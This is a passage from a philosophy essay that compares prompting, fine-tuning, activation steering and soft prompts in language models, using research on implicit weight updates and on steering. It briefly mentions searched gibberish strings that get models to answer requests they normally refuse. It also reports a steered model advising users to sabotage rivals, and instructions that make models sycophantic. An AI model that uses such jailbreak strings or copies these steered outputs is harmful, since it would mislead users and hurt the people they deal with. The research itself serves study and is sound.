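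Sean Aas's *In defence of mental integrity* gives a different reply to Blumenthal-Barby and Ubel. It compares mental integrity with the integrity of bodies, territories and data, each of which involves protecting a boundary to keep an underlying system integrated. Aas argues that crossing the mind's boundary without consent need not always be a trespass. Radio broadcasts and migrating birds, for example, constantly cross a country's borders without threatening its ability to function as a country, while an invading army does threaten it.

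This reply allows for perfume and dimmed lights, which people's minds absorb without much disturbance. It may also explain why arguments are usually harmless, since a person can check an argument against everything else she believes. Aas says that the right still faces many difficulties, including one from Douglas's own cases. Brightening a dream that Lucien never remembers seems to leave his mind as well integrated as before. If the right exists only to preserve integration, it is hard to see how the housemate infringes it, yet Dream Modulation was supposed to show that people need the right.

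Blumenthal-Barby and Ubel also call the right superfluous, because existing concepts such as autonomy, manipulation, privacy, bodily rights and harm explain what is wrong with most violations. Douglas's series of cases responds directly to the appeals to autonomy and the body. Harm doesn't explain what is wrong in Lucien's case either, since his dreams improve. Douglas also points out that on some influential accounts of manipulation, a neuroscientist who secretly tinkers with someone's beliefs manipulates her only if the resulting state is false, irrational or otherwise open to criticism. Implanting a true and sensible belief would not be manipulation on such an account, although it still seems wrong. Blumenthal-Barby and Ubel could reply that they said "most" violations, and that a few strange cases don't justify a new right. That is a fair point about what lawmakers should do, but it doesn't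 show that existing concepts capture everything wrong with such interventions.

### A reason for the line to matter

The car dealer who drugs his customer helps to show why sensitivity to reasons matters. Honest persuasion works only to the extent that the customer sees reasons to buy the car, so a bad car is harder to sell to a better-informed customer. The drug would make the customer want even a car with no engine, so the car's merits would not limit the dealer's power over what the customer wants.

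Secrecy and the intrusion on the customer's body also make the drug objectionable, but they aren't the only objections to it. Suppose the dealer puts up a sign saying that his showroom plays a tone that makes most people want whatever they are looking at. Nothing enters anyone's body and nobody is deceived. A customer who needs a car and has no other dealer nearby still seems to have a serious complaint about the tone, much the same as he would have about the drug.

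Calming Walls suggests that not every influence that is insensitive to reasons is wrong. But a line can be principled without settling every case, and this one is, because it rests on a stated feature and people can explain why that feature matters. It differs from the line between direct and indirect influence, since the tone reaches the customer through his ears, while Ana's implant acts directly on her brain but leaves the judgement to her.

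## Whether learning from a prompt is a hidden form of fine-tuning

The boundary between changing a language model's weights and prompting it looks sharp, but a result published by Google researchers in July 2025 seems to remove it. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model given a prompt produces exactly the output it would have produced without the prompt if its weights had been different. The prompt leaves the actual weights unchanged, but the result could be read as showing that prompting is a hidden form of fine-tuning.

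### From the prompt to the answer

Suppose a prompt pairs "sea" with "mer" and "bread" with "pain", then ends with "cheese". The model replaces each word, or piece of a word, with a vector. It then passes the vectors through a series of blocks, each with two main parts.

The first part is attention, which lets earlier words affect the vectors of later ones. For "cheese", it adds up vectors computed from all the words so far, counting a word's vector more heavily the better that word matches "cheese". The resulting vector can carry information about the examples, such as that they are translations into French. The second part is a feed-forward layer, which handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights, *W*, and then does further calculations. After the last block, the model turns the final vector into probabilities for the next word, and a good model will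 give "fromage" a high one.

When the feed-forward layer processes "cheese", it receives only the vector that attention has produced there. The proof relies on the fact that the examples can affect the layer only by changing that vector.

### A change of weights with the same result

Let *a* be the vector that attention produces for the question alone, and *a*′ the vector it produces when the examples come first. With the examples, the feed-forward layer starts by computing *W*·*a*′. Dherin and colleagues look for a change of weights, Δ*W*, that would give the same result without them:

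*W*·*a*′ = (*W* + Δ*W*)·*a*.

Subtracting *W*·*a* from both sides leaves Δ*W*·*a* = *W*(*a*′ − *a*). So Δ*W* has to turn *a* into whatever the examples added. One matrix that does this is

Δ*W* = *W*(*a*′ − *a*)*a*ᵀ / ‖*a*‖²,

where *a*ᵀ is *a* laid out as a row and ‖*a*‖² is the sum of the squares of its entries. Multiplying a row by the matching column gives a single number, and *a*ᵀ·*a* is just ‖*a*‖². So when this Δ*W* multiplies *a*, the two cancel and leave *W*(*a*′ − *a*), as required. The formula works whenever *a* isn't zero. Everything after the first multiplication then receives the same numbers as before, so the block's output is the same too.

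A model's vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, but two are enough for an illustration. Let *W* = [[1, 2], [0, 1]], written row by row, and suppose the examples change the vector from *a* = (2, 0) to *a*′ = (2, 1).

1. With the examples, the layer computes *W*·*a*′ = (1×2 + 2×1, 0×2 + 1×1) = (4, 1).
2. The examples changed the vector by *a*′ − *a* = (0, 1), and *W* turns this into (2, 1).
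3. Multiplying the column (2, 1) by the row (2, 0) gives [[4, 0], [2, 0]]. Dividing by ‖*a*‖² = 4 gives Δ*W* = [[1, 0], [0.5, 0]].
4. Without the examples, the altered weights are *W* + Δ*W* = [[2, 2], [0.5, 1]], and multiplying them by *a* = (2, 0) gives (4, 1) again.

We now keep the altered weights and ask a second question, for which attention alone produces (0, 2). The original weights turn this into (4, 2), and the altered weights give the same result because Δ*W*·(0, 2) = (0, 0).

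If the examples were still in the prompt, they might well change the second vector, say from (0, 2) to (1, 2), and the layer would then compute (5, 2). Matching that output without the examples takes a different update, [[0, 0.5], [0, 0]]. Fine-tuning, by contrast, gives the model one new set of weights, which it uses for every question until someone changes them again.

In this small example we could add the two updates together, and the sum would handle both questions. But it may fail on a third. Suppose the third question's vector is (2, 2), the sum of the other two. The combined update must then add (3, 1) to the result, the sum of what it added for the others. This is correct only if the examples change the third vector by exactly (1, 1), and attention in an ordinary language model won't necessarily change it by that amount. Dherin and colleagues accept that, in general, no single fixed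 update can represent a prompt exactly.

### Skip connections and real models

Most language models also have skip connections, which carry a vector past a layer and add it to the layer's output. The block's output then includes both *a*′ and the feed-forward layer's output. Changing *W* corrects only the feed-forward layer's output. To correct the vector carried past it, Dherin and colleagues add *a*′ − *a* to the layer's bias, a set of weights that the layer adds to its output whatever its input. In the example, this extra term is (0, 1). It works much like activation steering, since it adds a vector.

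Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, pointed out that the original version of this result didn't quite fit the standard design. Its input to the feed-forward layer omitted the question's own vector, which the skip connection carries past attention. In December 2025 they corrected this and extended the result to every position in the text, with a separate update for each, to every block, and to blocks that rescale their vectors with layer normalisation.

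Both papers tested the mathematics on models trained for linear regression. In each test, the model is given pairs of inputs and outputs from a linear function it wasn't trained on, and must predict the output for a new input. Innocenti and Achour used models with five blocks and found an excellent match between the ordinary model with the examples and the altered model without them. Dherin and colleagues, in a revised version of their paper, used ten blocks and found differences of only about 0.000001. We should expect close agreement, because the equality is a theorem. The tests show that small rounding errors don't build up and spoil it.

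Some of the same researchers then did this with working language models. In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. They then removed the prompt and altered the weights instead. At full numerical precision, the altered model chose the same word, or piece of a word, as the original at every step. At lower precision, the two agreed 87.5% of the time, until the researchers switched to a more stable version of the update. But they had to calculate new weights for each step, using the prompt and everything the model had written so far.

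### Making the update permanent

If a prompt were really a kind of fine-tuning, someone ought to be able to write its update into the weights, delete the prompt and keep the benefit. Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, tried this on a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They used six simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, translating a word into French and doubling a number. For each task they had sixteen examples, which they used in several ways. Their average results were:

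| What Skianis and Likas did | Accuracy on new questions, with no examples in the prompt unless stated |
|---|---|
| Left the model alone | 0.3% |
| Put the sixteen examples in the prompt | 89.3% |
| Wrote the implicit update into the weights | 12.8% |
| Fine-tuned all the weights on the examples | 86.5% |
| Had another AI model, Claude Fable 5.1, edit the weights | 88.5%, counting only the runs it finished |

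The implicit update scored 59% on capitals but zero on translation and both arithmetic tasks. Skianis and Likas tried it at different layers and strengths but didn't otherwise adapt it, so a modified version might score higher. We would still expect low scores from the two-question example, since there is no reason for an update calculated for one question to work for the next.

The last row of the table shows that a lasting change to a model's weights can reproduce much of what examples in a prompt do, but the effect was less robust to rewording. When Skianis and Likas rephrased the test as a question and answer, accuracy fell to 13% for the model whose weights Claude Fable 5.1 had edited, but stayed at 89% for the original model with the examples in its prompt. In another experiment, they told the AI editors in advance that the edited models would be scored on four different wordings. Those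 models averaged 78% across the wordings, compared with 88% for prompting.

Dherin and colleagues also looked for a single update that works approximately across questions. They took one prompt, calculated the exact update for each of up to a hundred questions, and found the single update closest to all of them. The more questions they used to fit this "thought patch", the better it did on questions they hadn't used. So a prompt may have a good permanent substitute, at least in the one-block model they tested, but someone has to construct it.

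### Whether prompts perform gradient descent

The idea that models fine-tune themselves on their prompts is older than the implicit update. Engineers usually fine-tune by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the weights in the direction that most reduces the model's error on the training examples. In late 2022, three groups argued that in-context learning works in a similar way.

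Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, proved that a model's weights could be set so that it carries out gradient descent on a much smaller linear model, stored in its activations, as it reads examples. But when they trained models on linear regression, the predictions were closer to those of ordinary least squares, which calculates the best-fitting line directly, than to those of a single step or pass of gradient descent. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, found a simpler construction that performs one step of gradient descent in one simplified attention layer, and showed that training on regression problems can produce such weights. They expected their findings to explain only "a limited part of a complex process".

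Even if these two groups are right about language models as well, it wouldn't follow that a prompt fine-tunes the language model. Gradient descent would be improving the small model in the language model's activations, while the language model's own weights stayed the same.

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, made the bolder claim that in-context learning is "implicit finetuning" of the model itself. They showed that a simplified version of attention to examples has the same mathematical form as a weight matrix updated by gradient descent. They also compared prompting with fine-tuning in two language models on six classification tasks. On average, prompting also corrected more than 85% of the answers that fine-tuning corrected.

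That figure is less impressive than it sounds. On one task, judging the sentiment of sentences, prompting the smaller model corrected 92% of the errors that fine-tuning corrected. But prompting got 93% of all the sentences right, so a large overlap was likely however prompting worked. Fine-tuning, which Dai and colleagues restricted to one pass through the examples and to certain weights, got only 74% right. A difference that large would be surprising if the two were the same process.

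Later researchers had trouble confirming the claim. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison using untrained networks. These networks can't learn from examples in a prompt, yet on one of the main measures prompting and fine-tuning looked slightly more alike in them than in trained models. Deutch and colleagues also noticed that when a model reads a prompt, each layer depends only on the layers before it, whereas in gradient descent the change to a layer also depends on the layers after it.

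Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, used the order of the examples to test whether learning from a prompt is equivalent to gradient descent. Order makes a considerable difference in a prompt but none in standard gradient descent, which averages the error over all the examples. Other versions of gradient descent take examples one at a time, so order can affect them too. Shen and colleagues tested some of these on the language model LLaMa-7B and found that prompting was still much more sensitive to order and changed the model's probabilities in different ways from fine-tuning. They couldn't test every part of the model that a prompt might in effect be training, and they concluded that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis".

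In their version of the claim, Dherin and colleagues show that if we add a prompt's words one at a time, the resulting changes in the implicit update have the form of gradient descent. They acknowledge that any sequence of changes can be given that form. Gradient descent reduces a measure of error, and here the measure can be different at every step, so the form alone doesn't show that the changes reduce any single measure. They offer better evidence from a model with one block, where the implicit updates reduced error on regression problems in much the same way as real fine-tuning and pointed in similar directions.

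Work from 2026 has not settled the question. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, extend the comparison to prompts that include a score for each example. They relate learning from these prompts to a method of reinforcement learning, but the match is exact only under simplifying conditions. *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) found that in-context learning behaves like gradient descent and also like a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new item by copying the labels of the most similar examples. A nearest-neighbour classifier doesn't adjust any weights, so behaving like gradient descent is weak evidence that a model is adjusting weights. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models, still calls the mechanism an open question.

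The effects of fine-tuning and prompting also diverge as a model gets better at a task. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) taught artificial languages to eighteen models, using the same strings of symbols either as training data or as examples in a prompt. The two methods led a model to assign similar probabilities to new strings when it had only partly learned a language, but the probabilities became less alike as it learned the language better from more examples. Fine-tuning generally taught the languages better, and the results of prompting depended much more on which symbols a language used.

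### One result, two descriptions

The implicit update is a theorem regardless of how the debate about gradient descent turns out, so a defender of the argument from physical mediation can use it. She can say that the boundary between changing a model's weights and giving it a prompt depends only on how we choose to describe the same event.

Dherin and colleagues call the weight update implicit because it belongs to a computation that is "never performed on the hardware". They don't say that learning from a prompt is a hidden form of fine-tuning. The model's weights are the same before, during and after its answer, and an engineer who recorded every number in the computer's memory would not find the update, Δ*W*, among them.

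A shop discount is a parallel case. A customer with a £2 coupon buys a £10 book for £8, the same amount she would have paid if the shop had cut the price to £8. But the book's price is still £10, so the next customer will pay that unless she has a coupon too. You can't tell from the total on the bill whether the customer used a coupon or the shop cut the price, but you can tell from the label on the book.

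The formula for Δ*W* also contains *a*′, the vector that attention produces after the model has read the examples, so nobody can calculate the update without first finding out what the prompt does. Goldwaser and colleagues begin their procedure by running the model with the prompt and recording the output of every block. Since the update is calculated from the prompt's effect, it can't be how the prompt produces that effect.

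More than one update can also match the prompt's effect on a given question. In the worked example, [[1, 1], [0.5, 0.5]] would have turned the first question's (2, 0) into (4, 1), as [[1, 0], [0.5, 0]] does. But it would also have changed the answer to the second question from (4, 2) to (6, 3), while [[1, 0], [0.5, 0]] leaves that answer unchanged. Dherin and colleagues choose the smallest update, which is sensible, but nothing in the prompt requires that choice. An engineer who had fine-tuned the model could look up which of these updates she had made.

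The theorem is also too general to show that prompting is a kind of training. It holds for any prompt, including one that contains nothing to learn, and for any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network. Such a network gains nothing from examples, but every prompt still has a corresponding Δ*W*.

The same reasoning also works in reverse. Suppose an engineer fine-tunes a layer, changing its weights from *W* to *W* + *M*. For any one question, the layer now computes *W*·*a* + *M*·*a*. The old weights would have given the same result if someone had added the vector *M*·*a* to the layer's output. If the first rewriting showed that a prompt secretly changes the weights, this one would show that fine-tuning secretly leaves them unchanged, which is absurd. Goldwaser and colleagues rightly conclude from their own version of the theorem that a model doesn't necessarily carry out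 this learning process just because a prompt's effect can be rewritten as a change of weights. Shen and colleagues make a similar point about sorting, where two programs can put a list into the same order by different steps.

The theorem does refute the claim that a prompt can produce answers that no change of weights could, because for any single answer, some change of weights would have worked just as well. Someone could again argue from identical results, saying that learning from a prompt is fine-tuning because only the answer matters, but this argument is weaker here than it was for therapy and drugs because the results are identical for only one step of one answer.

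Fine-tuning affects later questions in ways that a prompt doesn't, which should matter even to someone who thinks the choice of means matters only through its effects. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (2026), for example, analyses why fine-tuning a model for one task can make it worse at learning other tasks from prompts. Engineers can narrow this gap by putting the same instructions before every conversation, or by loading fine-tuned weights for one conversation and then discarding them. But a company can withdraw its instructions just by deleting them, whereas one that has overwritten a model's weights without keeping a copy may be unable to get the old model back.

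## Whether steering and prompting reach the same internal states

Steering and prompting both leave a language model's weights unchanged, so we can't distinguish them by whether they change the weights. If the two methods could also produce the same activations, defenders of the argument from physical mediation could cite them as a good example of a direct and an indirect method that do not differ in kind.

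### Writing a prompt as steering

Suppose a model is instructed to flatter people, and it writes a glowing reply when a user asks whether her poem is any good. An engineer can run the same question and reply through the model again without the instruction and record the activations at each word of the reply. Subtracting these from the first run's activations gives one vector for each word at each layer. At any one layer, adding those vectors to the second run's activations gives exactly the first run's.

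*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) uses this subtraction to treat prompting as a kind of activation steering. Like the implicit weight change, the resulting vectors are calculated from the prompt's effect, so they can't explain it. A more interesting question is whether a simple rule could generate similar vectors without the prompt.

Steering usually adds the same vector, at the same strength, to the activations at every word. A prompt's effect varies from word to word. Heyman and Vandeputte studied replies that an instruction had made sycophantic, and found that the instruction had changed the activations a lot at some words and hardly at all at others. The large changes tended to come at breaks between sentences and at points where the reply could have become more or less flattering.

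They therefore designed a replacement for the prompt that keeps a single direction at each layer but varies the strength from word to word. If *h* is the activations at some word, the replacement adds α*λz*, where *z* is the direction, α is an overall strength that the engineer sets, and

*λ* = max(0, *w*·*h* + *b*).

The strength *λ* depends on *h*, so the replacement can push hard at one word and leave the next alone. Training sets *z*, *w* and *b* to make the activations as close as possible to those the prompt would have produced. In the most thorough version, every layer has its own *z*, *w* and *b*. The researchers compared this version with prompting on three tests:

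| Test | Model | Score with the prompt | Score with the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing a trait, such as sycophancy (out of 100) | Llama-3.2-3B | 91.5 | 92.5 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 95.7 | 96.4 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 71.6 | 83.9 |
| Working a given concept into a good answer (out of 2) | Gemma-2-2B | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| | Gemma-2-9B | 1.08 | 1.12 |
| Following an instruction about format (%) | Phi-3-mini | 72.5 | 48.8 |
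| | Gemma-2-2B | 66.8 | 61.2 |
| | Mistral-7B | 61.8 | 54.1 |
| | Gemma-2-9B | 85.7 | 71.3 |

The replacement did at least as well as the prompt at bringing out a trait or a concept, but worse on format. Some format instructions include a detail, such as how many sections to write, and one direction can't convey both "use sections" and "use three". A second version, trained to reproduce the wording of prompted replies instead of their activations, did better on format than the first in all four models, so matching a prompt's activations and matching its results are partly separate goals.

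The scores don't show whether the internal states were alike. To test that, Heyman and Vandeputte measured how much activations differed between instructions that asked for sycophancy in different words. In Llama-3.2-3B, from the tenth layer onwards, the steering that replaced the original instruction produced activations closer to that instruction's than a paraphrase did. They report similar trends for other models and traits.

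Steering at only one layer matched the prompted activations much less closely. At that layer, the steered activations were further from the prompted ones than the unsteered activations were, although the gap narrowed in later layers.

### Exact agreement in one attention head

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, looked for an exact match rather than a close one, and found it in a small part of a model. Each attention layer has several heads, and each head takes its own weighted average of vectors, called values, from the words so far. The weights here are how much each word counts in the average, not the weights set by training.

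A simplified example, in which the values are single numbers, shows how steering one word can stand in for adding another. Suppose that one word in a question has weight 1 and value 2, and that the remaining words together have weight 4 and value 0. Someone adds a one-word prompt with weight 3 and value 10. The head's output is then

(1×2 + 4×0 + 3×10) / (1 + 4 + 3) = 4.

Without the prompt, the output would be 2/5, or 0.4. An engineer who wants an output of 4 without the prompt can steer the first word until its weight is 4 and its value is 8. The output is then (4×8 + 4×0) / (4 + 4), which is also 4. The steered word has the same effect as two words because it has their combined weight and average value.

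To do this, the engineer must set the word's weight and value separately, although both depend on the same activations. Zhu and Zhu prove that she can if moving the word's activations in some direction changes its weight but not its value. In symbols, there must be a vector *z* such that *W*ᵥ*z* = 0 and (*W*_Q*h*)·(*W*_K*z*) ≠ 0. Here *h* is the activations of the word the head is processing, *W*ᵥ is the matrix that calculates values, and *W*_Q and *W*_K are the matrices that determine how well two words match. This condition is usually easy to meet, because a head's values have far fewer entries than the activations, so many directions leave the value unchanged.

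The match is exact for a single head, but only if all the other activations stay fixed. A layer has many heads that receive the same steered word, and the vector that suits one may be wrong for another. Zhu and Zhu give the exact condition for a single vector to match the combined output of all the heads in a layer, and show that sometimes no vector meets it. In one of their examples, an engineer could match either of two heads, but not both with the same vector. They also say that their theorem doesn't establish a match across a whole run of the model, because steering an early layer changes what every later layer receives. When they tested attention in the model OLMo 3 7B, the mismatch tended to grow as they made the prompt longer.

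Zhu and Zhu also found that steering can resemble prompting in how long its effects last. A prompt is given once, at the start, whereas engineers often steer at every word of the reply. Zhu and Zhu tried steering only at the last word, or piece of a word, of the input. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the effect of continuous steering and did less harm to the models' other abilities. In two of the tasks, it influenced how a model set out its final answer to a mathematics problem, after the model had written out all its reasoning. The experiments don't show whether the effect persisted in the altered activations or in the words that the steering had led the model to write. If it was in the words, the model was by then responding to text, much as it responds to a prompt.

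### Starting points and evidence

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) use Bayes' rule to describe how steering and prompting affect a model's behaviour when it chooses between two ways of answering, such as answering as a narcissist would or not. In Bayesian reasoning, someone starts with a prior, which is how likely she thinks something is before she sees the evidence, and then updates it on that evidence. On their account, steering changes the model's prior, and examples in the prompt add evidence.

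The two effects add up if we measure them in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of one answer divided by the probability of the other. Their equation is, in slightly simplified notation,

log-odds = *b* + *am* + *gN*ᵏ,

where *b* is the model's starting point, *m* is the steering strength and *N* is the number of examples. The researchers fit *a*, *b*, *g* and *k* to the model's behaviour. Because *k* is less than 1, each new example counts for less than the one before.

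Suppose a model starts at log-odds of −4, which means it gives the narcissist's answer about 2% of the time. Adding 2 to the log-odds, through either steering or examples, raises this to 12%. Adding 2 through each brings the log-odds to 0 and the probability to 50%, and another 2 from either source would bring it to 88%. Equal additions to the log-odds therefore change the probability little at first and much more later, which helps explain why a model's behaviour can change suddenly after many examples have had hardly any effect.

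Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model up to 128 examples of answers in a particular character, then asked whether it would say various statements while steering it by different amounts. Across five characters, the equation's predictions for steering strengths they had left out of the fitting had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. The equation also predicted well how many examples were needed to switch the model from one way of answering to the other. But it failed when they steered very strongly, and in some models, such as phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. They studied only choices between two options, and the equation fits a model's average behaviour better than its individual answers.

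Within those limits, this is strong evidence that steering and examples can substitute for each other, but weaker evidence that they play different roles. Bigelow and colleagues call steering a change of prior because the vector adds the same amount whatever the prompt contains. That name is reasonable, but the sum would be the same if we called the vector another piece of evidence with a fixed strength.

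Also, the equation describes the probability that the model gives an answer, and very different activations can produce the same probability. So even a perfect fit wouldn't show that steering and examples lead to the same internal state.

### States that no prompt reaches

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steering and prompting usually don't reach the same internal states. If an engineer steers a model with a fixed vector in the ordinary way, then with probability one, no prompt would have produced the same activations.

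The proof starts from the fact that prompts are countable. A prompt is a string of items from a fixed vocabulary, so someone could in principle list every prompt, and the list is finite because a model's input has a maximum length. But activations are vectors of real numbers, which can vary continuously. The activations that prompts produce are therefore like separate dots on a sheet of paper. The dots cover none of the paper's area, so a point chosen at random has no chance of landing exactly on one. Similarly, a random steering vector has no chance of moving the activations exactly to where a prompt would put them.

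Engineers don't choose their steering vectors at random, however. They often average a model's activations over prompts that bring out a trait and subtract the average over prompts that don't. Because such a vector is calculated from the model's own activations, adding it might conceivably produce activations that a prompt could also produce. To address this possibility, Mishra and colleagues adapt an argument from Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025). *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* proves that different prompts almost surely give different activations.

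Nikolaou and colleagues consider the distance between the activations that two different prompts produce. The square of this distance is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, which means it varies especially smoothly with them. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. So if the two prompts give different activations for even one setting of the weights, they do so for almost every setting. Nikolaou and colleagues construct such a setting for any two different prompts. They also show that if a model starts from random weights, ordinary training almost surely won't bring it to a setting where the activations match. To check this, they made billions of comparisons between prompts in six language models and found no two with the same activations.

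Mishra and colleagues apply this reasoning to the distance between a steered activation and a prompted one. A steering vector calculated by subtracting averages also depends smoothly on the weights, so again they need only one setting of the weights at which the distance isn't zero. They construct one under mild assumptions about the prompts used to calculate the vector, such as that the prompts aren't all the same length.

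An engineer could still make one prompt's activations exactly match another's at a single word by using the difference between them as her steering vector. But Mishra and colleagues prove that if she keeps adding the same vector, the activations will almost surely not match at the next word.

Mishra and colleagues also searched for prompts that would produce the steered activations, using a method Nikolaou and colleagues had devised for recovering a prompt from its activations. The activations at each position depend only on the text up to that point, so the method works through the prompt one position at a time, trying every item in the vocabulary until one gives the right activations. They tested it on three small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with ten prompts for each of two steering vectors. The method recovered the prompts from unsteered activations, but with steered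 activations it failed at the first position for every model and prompt.

In one prompt, the researchers asked a Llama model how to advise someone who wanted to get ahead quickly in their career. Without steering, the model recommended setting clear goals, developing skills and building a network. With a vector for an evil character, it recommended not wasting time on mediocre people and sabotaging anyone who got in the way. The researchers then found the vocabulary item whose activations were nearest to the steered ones at each position. Together, these items reproduced the original question word for word. Given that question without steering, the model returned to its wholesome advice.

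Mishra and colleagues compare steering to a brain–computer interface that moves a person's muscles by external stimulation, bypassing her natural control. The comparison describes well how steering changes the activations, since the engineer adds the vector partway through the model's computation, after the text has been input. But the theorem is about where the activations end up. A stimulated arm might finish in the same position its owner would have chosen, and she would still be right to say she hadn't moved it.

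### How much the theorem rules out

The theorem is weaker than it sounds because it concerns only exact matches. If an engineer added a vector so small that it changed each activation by less than a millionth and didn't alter a single word of the reply, there would still almost surely be no prompt that produced exactly the same activations. The theorem therefore doesn't distinguish this harmless vector from the one that made the Llama model ruthless.

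Even when testing natural activations, Mishra and colleagues couldn't normally require an exact match, because processing many inputs together slightly changes a model's calculations. They instead counted an item as a match if it was far closer than the next best one. They confirmed that exact matches were possible by running inputs one at a time, but this was too slow for the whole search. The theorem also doesn't strictly cover real computers, which round numbers and so have only finitely many possible activations. However, a version of the Llama model with heavily rounded weights gave similar results.

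Nikolaou and colleagues' result also makes it less remarkable that no prompt gives the steered activations, because no two prompts give the same activations either. Adding a comma to a question almost surely puts the model in a state that no other text would produce. A steered state differs in that zero prompts lead to it instead of one.

The experiment gives a better idea of the gap's size than the theorem does. The steered activations were far from those of any item in the vocabulary, and in most cases the nearest items together still formed the original prompt. This remained true at higher steering strengths. So steering seems to have moved the model away from its response to the original prompt without bringing it close to its response to a different one.

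But the search considered only prompts of the same length as the original. The obvious way to get ruthless career advice from a model is to put an instruction before the question, which makes the prompt longer. Mishra and colleagues don't establish how close a prompt of any length could come to producing the steered activations. The exact theorem can't answer this question, and there are far too many possible prompts to try them all.

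Heyman and Vandeputte's results suggest that the answer depends on how the engineer steers. Their replacement came closer to a prompt's activations than a paraphrase did, but its strength varied from word to word, so the theorem, which covers only a fixed vector, doesn't apply to it. If an engineer adds the whole list of vectors she got by subtraction, she reproduces the prompted activations at that layer exactly. So steering can sometimes put a model in a state that a prompt could produce.

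Steering with the vectors that engineers ordinarily use produces different activations from prompting, and in the three small models they were very different, so steering is not just prompting by another method. Mishra and colleagues make this point against Bigelow and colleagues, whose account they call a useful abstraction. The two papers are compatible because Bigelow and colleagues predict how a model will answer, while Mishra and colleagues describe the activations behind the answer.

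The difference matters to people who test models. If an engineer can make a model behave badly by steering it, she hasn't shown that a user could do so by typing, since the user can't add vectors to the model's activations. The theorem doesn't rule this out, though, because a prompt might produce the same bad behavior through different activations.

Steering and prompting would differ in where the engineer intervenes even if they always led to the same internal state. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) classifies ways of adapting a model by what the engineer changes: the weights in fine-tuning, the input in prompting and the activations in steering.

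A principled line between steering and prompting also needs a reason why it matters, and the theorem offers no moral one. Suppose one company adds a vector that makes its model's answers slightly more cheerful, and another prompts its model to lie to customers about refunds. The first company has almost surely put its model in a state that no prompt could reach, and the second has not, but that is hardly a reason to object to the first.

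## Whether the lines drawn for people carry over to language models

Philosophers have given reasons why the lines they draw for people matter, but the boundary between prompted and steered activations comes with no such reason. The philosophers' lines may therefore be more useful for sorting ways of changing a language model. Whether someone could wrong a model by crossing one of them also depends on whether models have interests. That question is unsettled, but we can work out where the lines would fall without answering it.

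### Text as a sense

A language model's nearest equivalent to eyes and ears is its text input. If we draw Bublitz's line there, a prompt is an indirect influence, and a steering vector is a direct intervention because an engineer adds it partway through the computation. Fine-tuning is direct too, even when the training material is ordinary prose, because processing a document doesn't by itself change the model's weights. A separate program has to calculate how to change them, whereas reading a book itself changes a person's brain.

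The soft prompt is harder to place. A model normally starts by looking up each word, or piece of a word, in a table that gives its vector. A soft prompt skips the table. An engineer makes one as follows:

1. She chooses a number of vectors, say twenty, each as long as the vector for a word, and fills them with arbitrary starting values.
2. She puts them in front of the vectors for a question whose answer she knows, and runs the model.
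3. Gradient descent changes the twenty vectors slightly, in whatever direction makes the right answer more probable. The model's weights stay as they were.
4. She repeats this with many questions, then saves the vectors and puts them in front of every question that users ask.

Suppose vectors had only two entries, and the table listed "cheerful" as (1, 0) and "formal" as (0, 1). Training might produce (0.7, −2.3), which isn't the vector for any word, so no user could type it. Ostermann and colleagues class the method among the forms of fine-tuning that need less computation, because it relies on training even though it doesn't change the model's weights.

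Whether a soft prompt is an indirect influence depends on what we count as the model's senses. If they are the point where vectors enter the model, a soft prompt comes through them like any other input. If they also include the embedding table that turns tokens into vectors, as sight includes the retina, a soft prompt bypasses them.

It can't matter much that a soft prompt corresponds to no words, because the same is true of pictures. *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a separate network turns an image into 256 vectors, which the language model Gemma-3-27B processes alongside the text. Those vectors are plainly ordinary input. They depend on what the picture shows, whereas the vectors in a soft prompt depend only on what produced the right answers in training.

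Researchers have used a similar search over real words to find strings of gibberish that make models answer requests they would normally refuse. Anyone can type such a string, so it counts as an indirect influence, yet it works much like the flashing image that gave Kurt Eichenwald a seizure. If soft prompts count as direct, drawing the line at the senses groups the gibberish with polite requests, and groups a soft prompt that only makes answers more formal with steering. That grouping is backwards if the line is meant to identify influences that deserve suspicion.

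### Whether a model notices an inserted concept

Bublitz cares about the senses because he thinks people have more control over what comes through them. A model has some control over a prompt, since it can decline an instruction or point out what is wrong with it. It could respond similarly to steering only if it detected it.

Jack Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Anthropic's Claude models notice when someone alters their activations. To make a vector for a word such as "bread", he recorded a model's activations just before it answered a request to talk about bread, and subtracted its average activations for other words. He told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into it, and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. On some trials he added the vector for one of fifty words to the model's activations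 while it processed this question and replied, and on others he added nothing.

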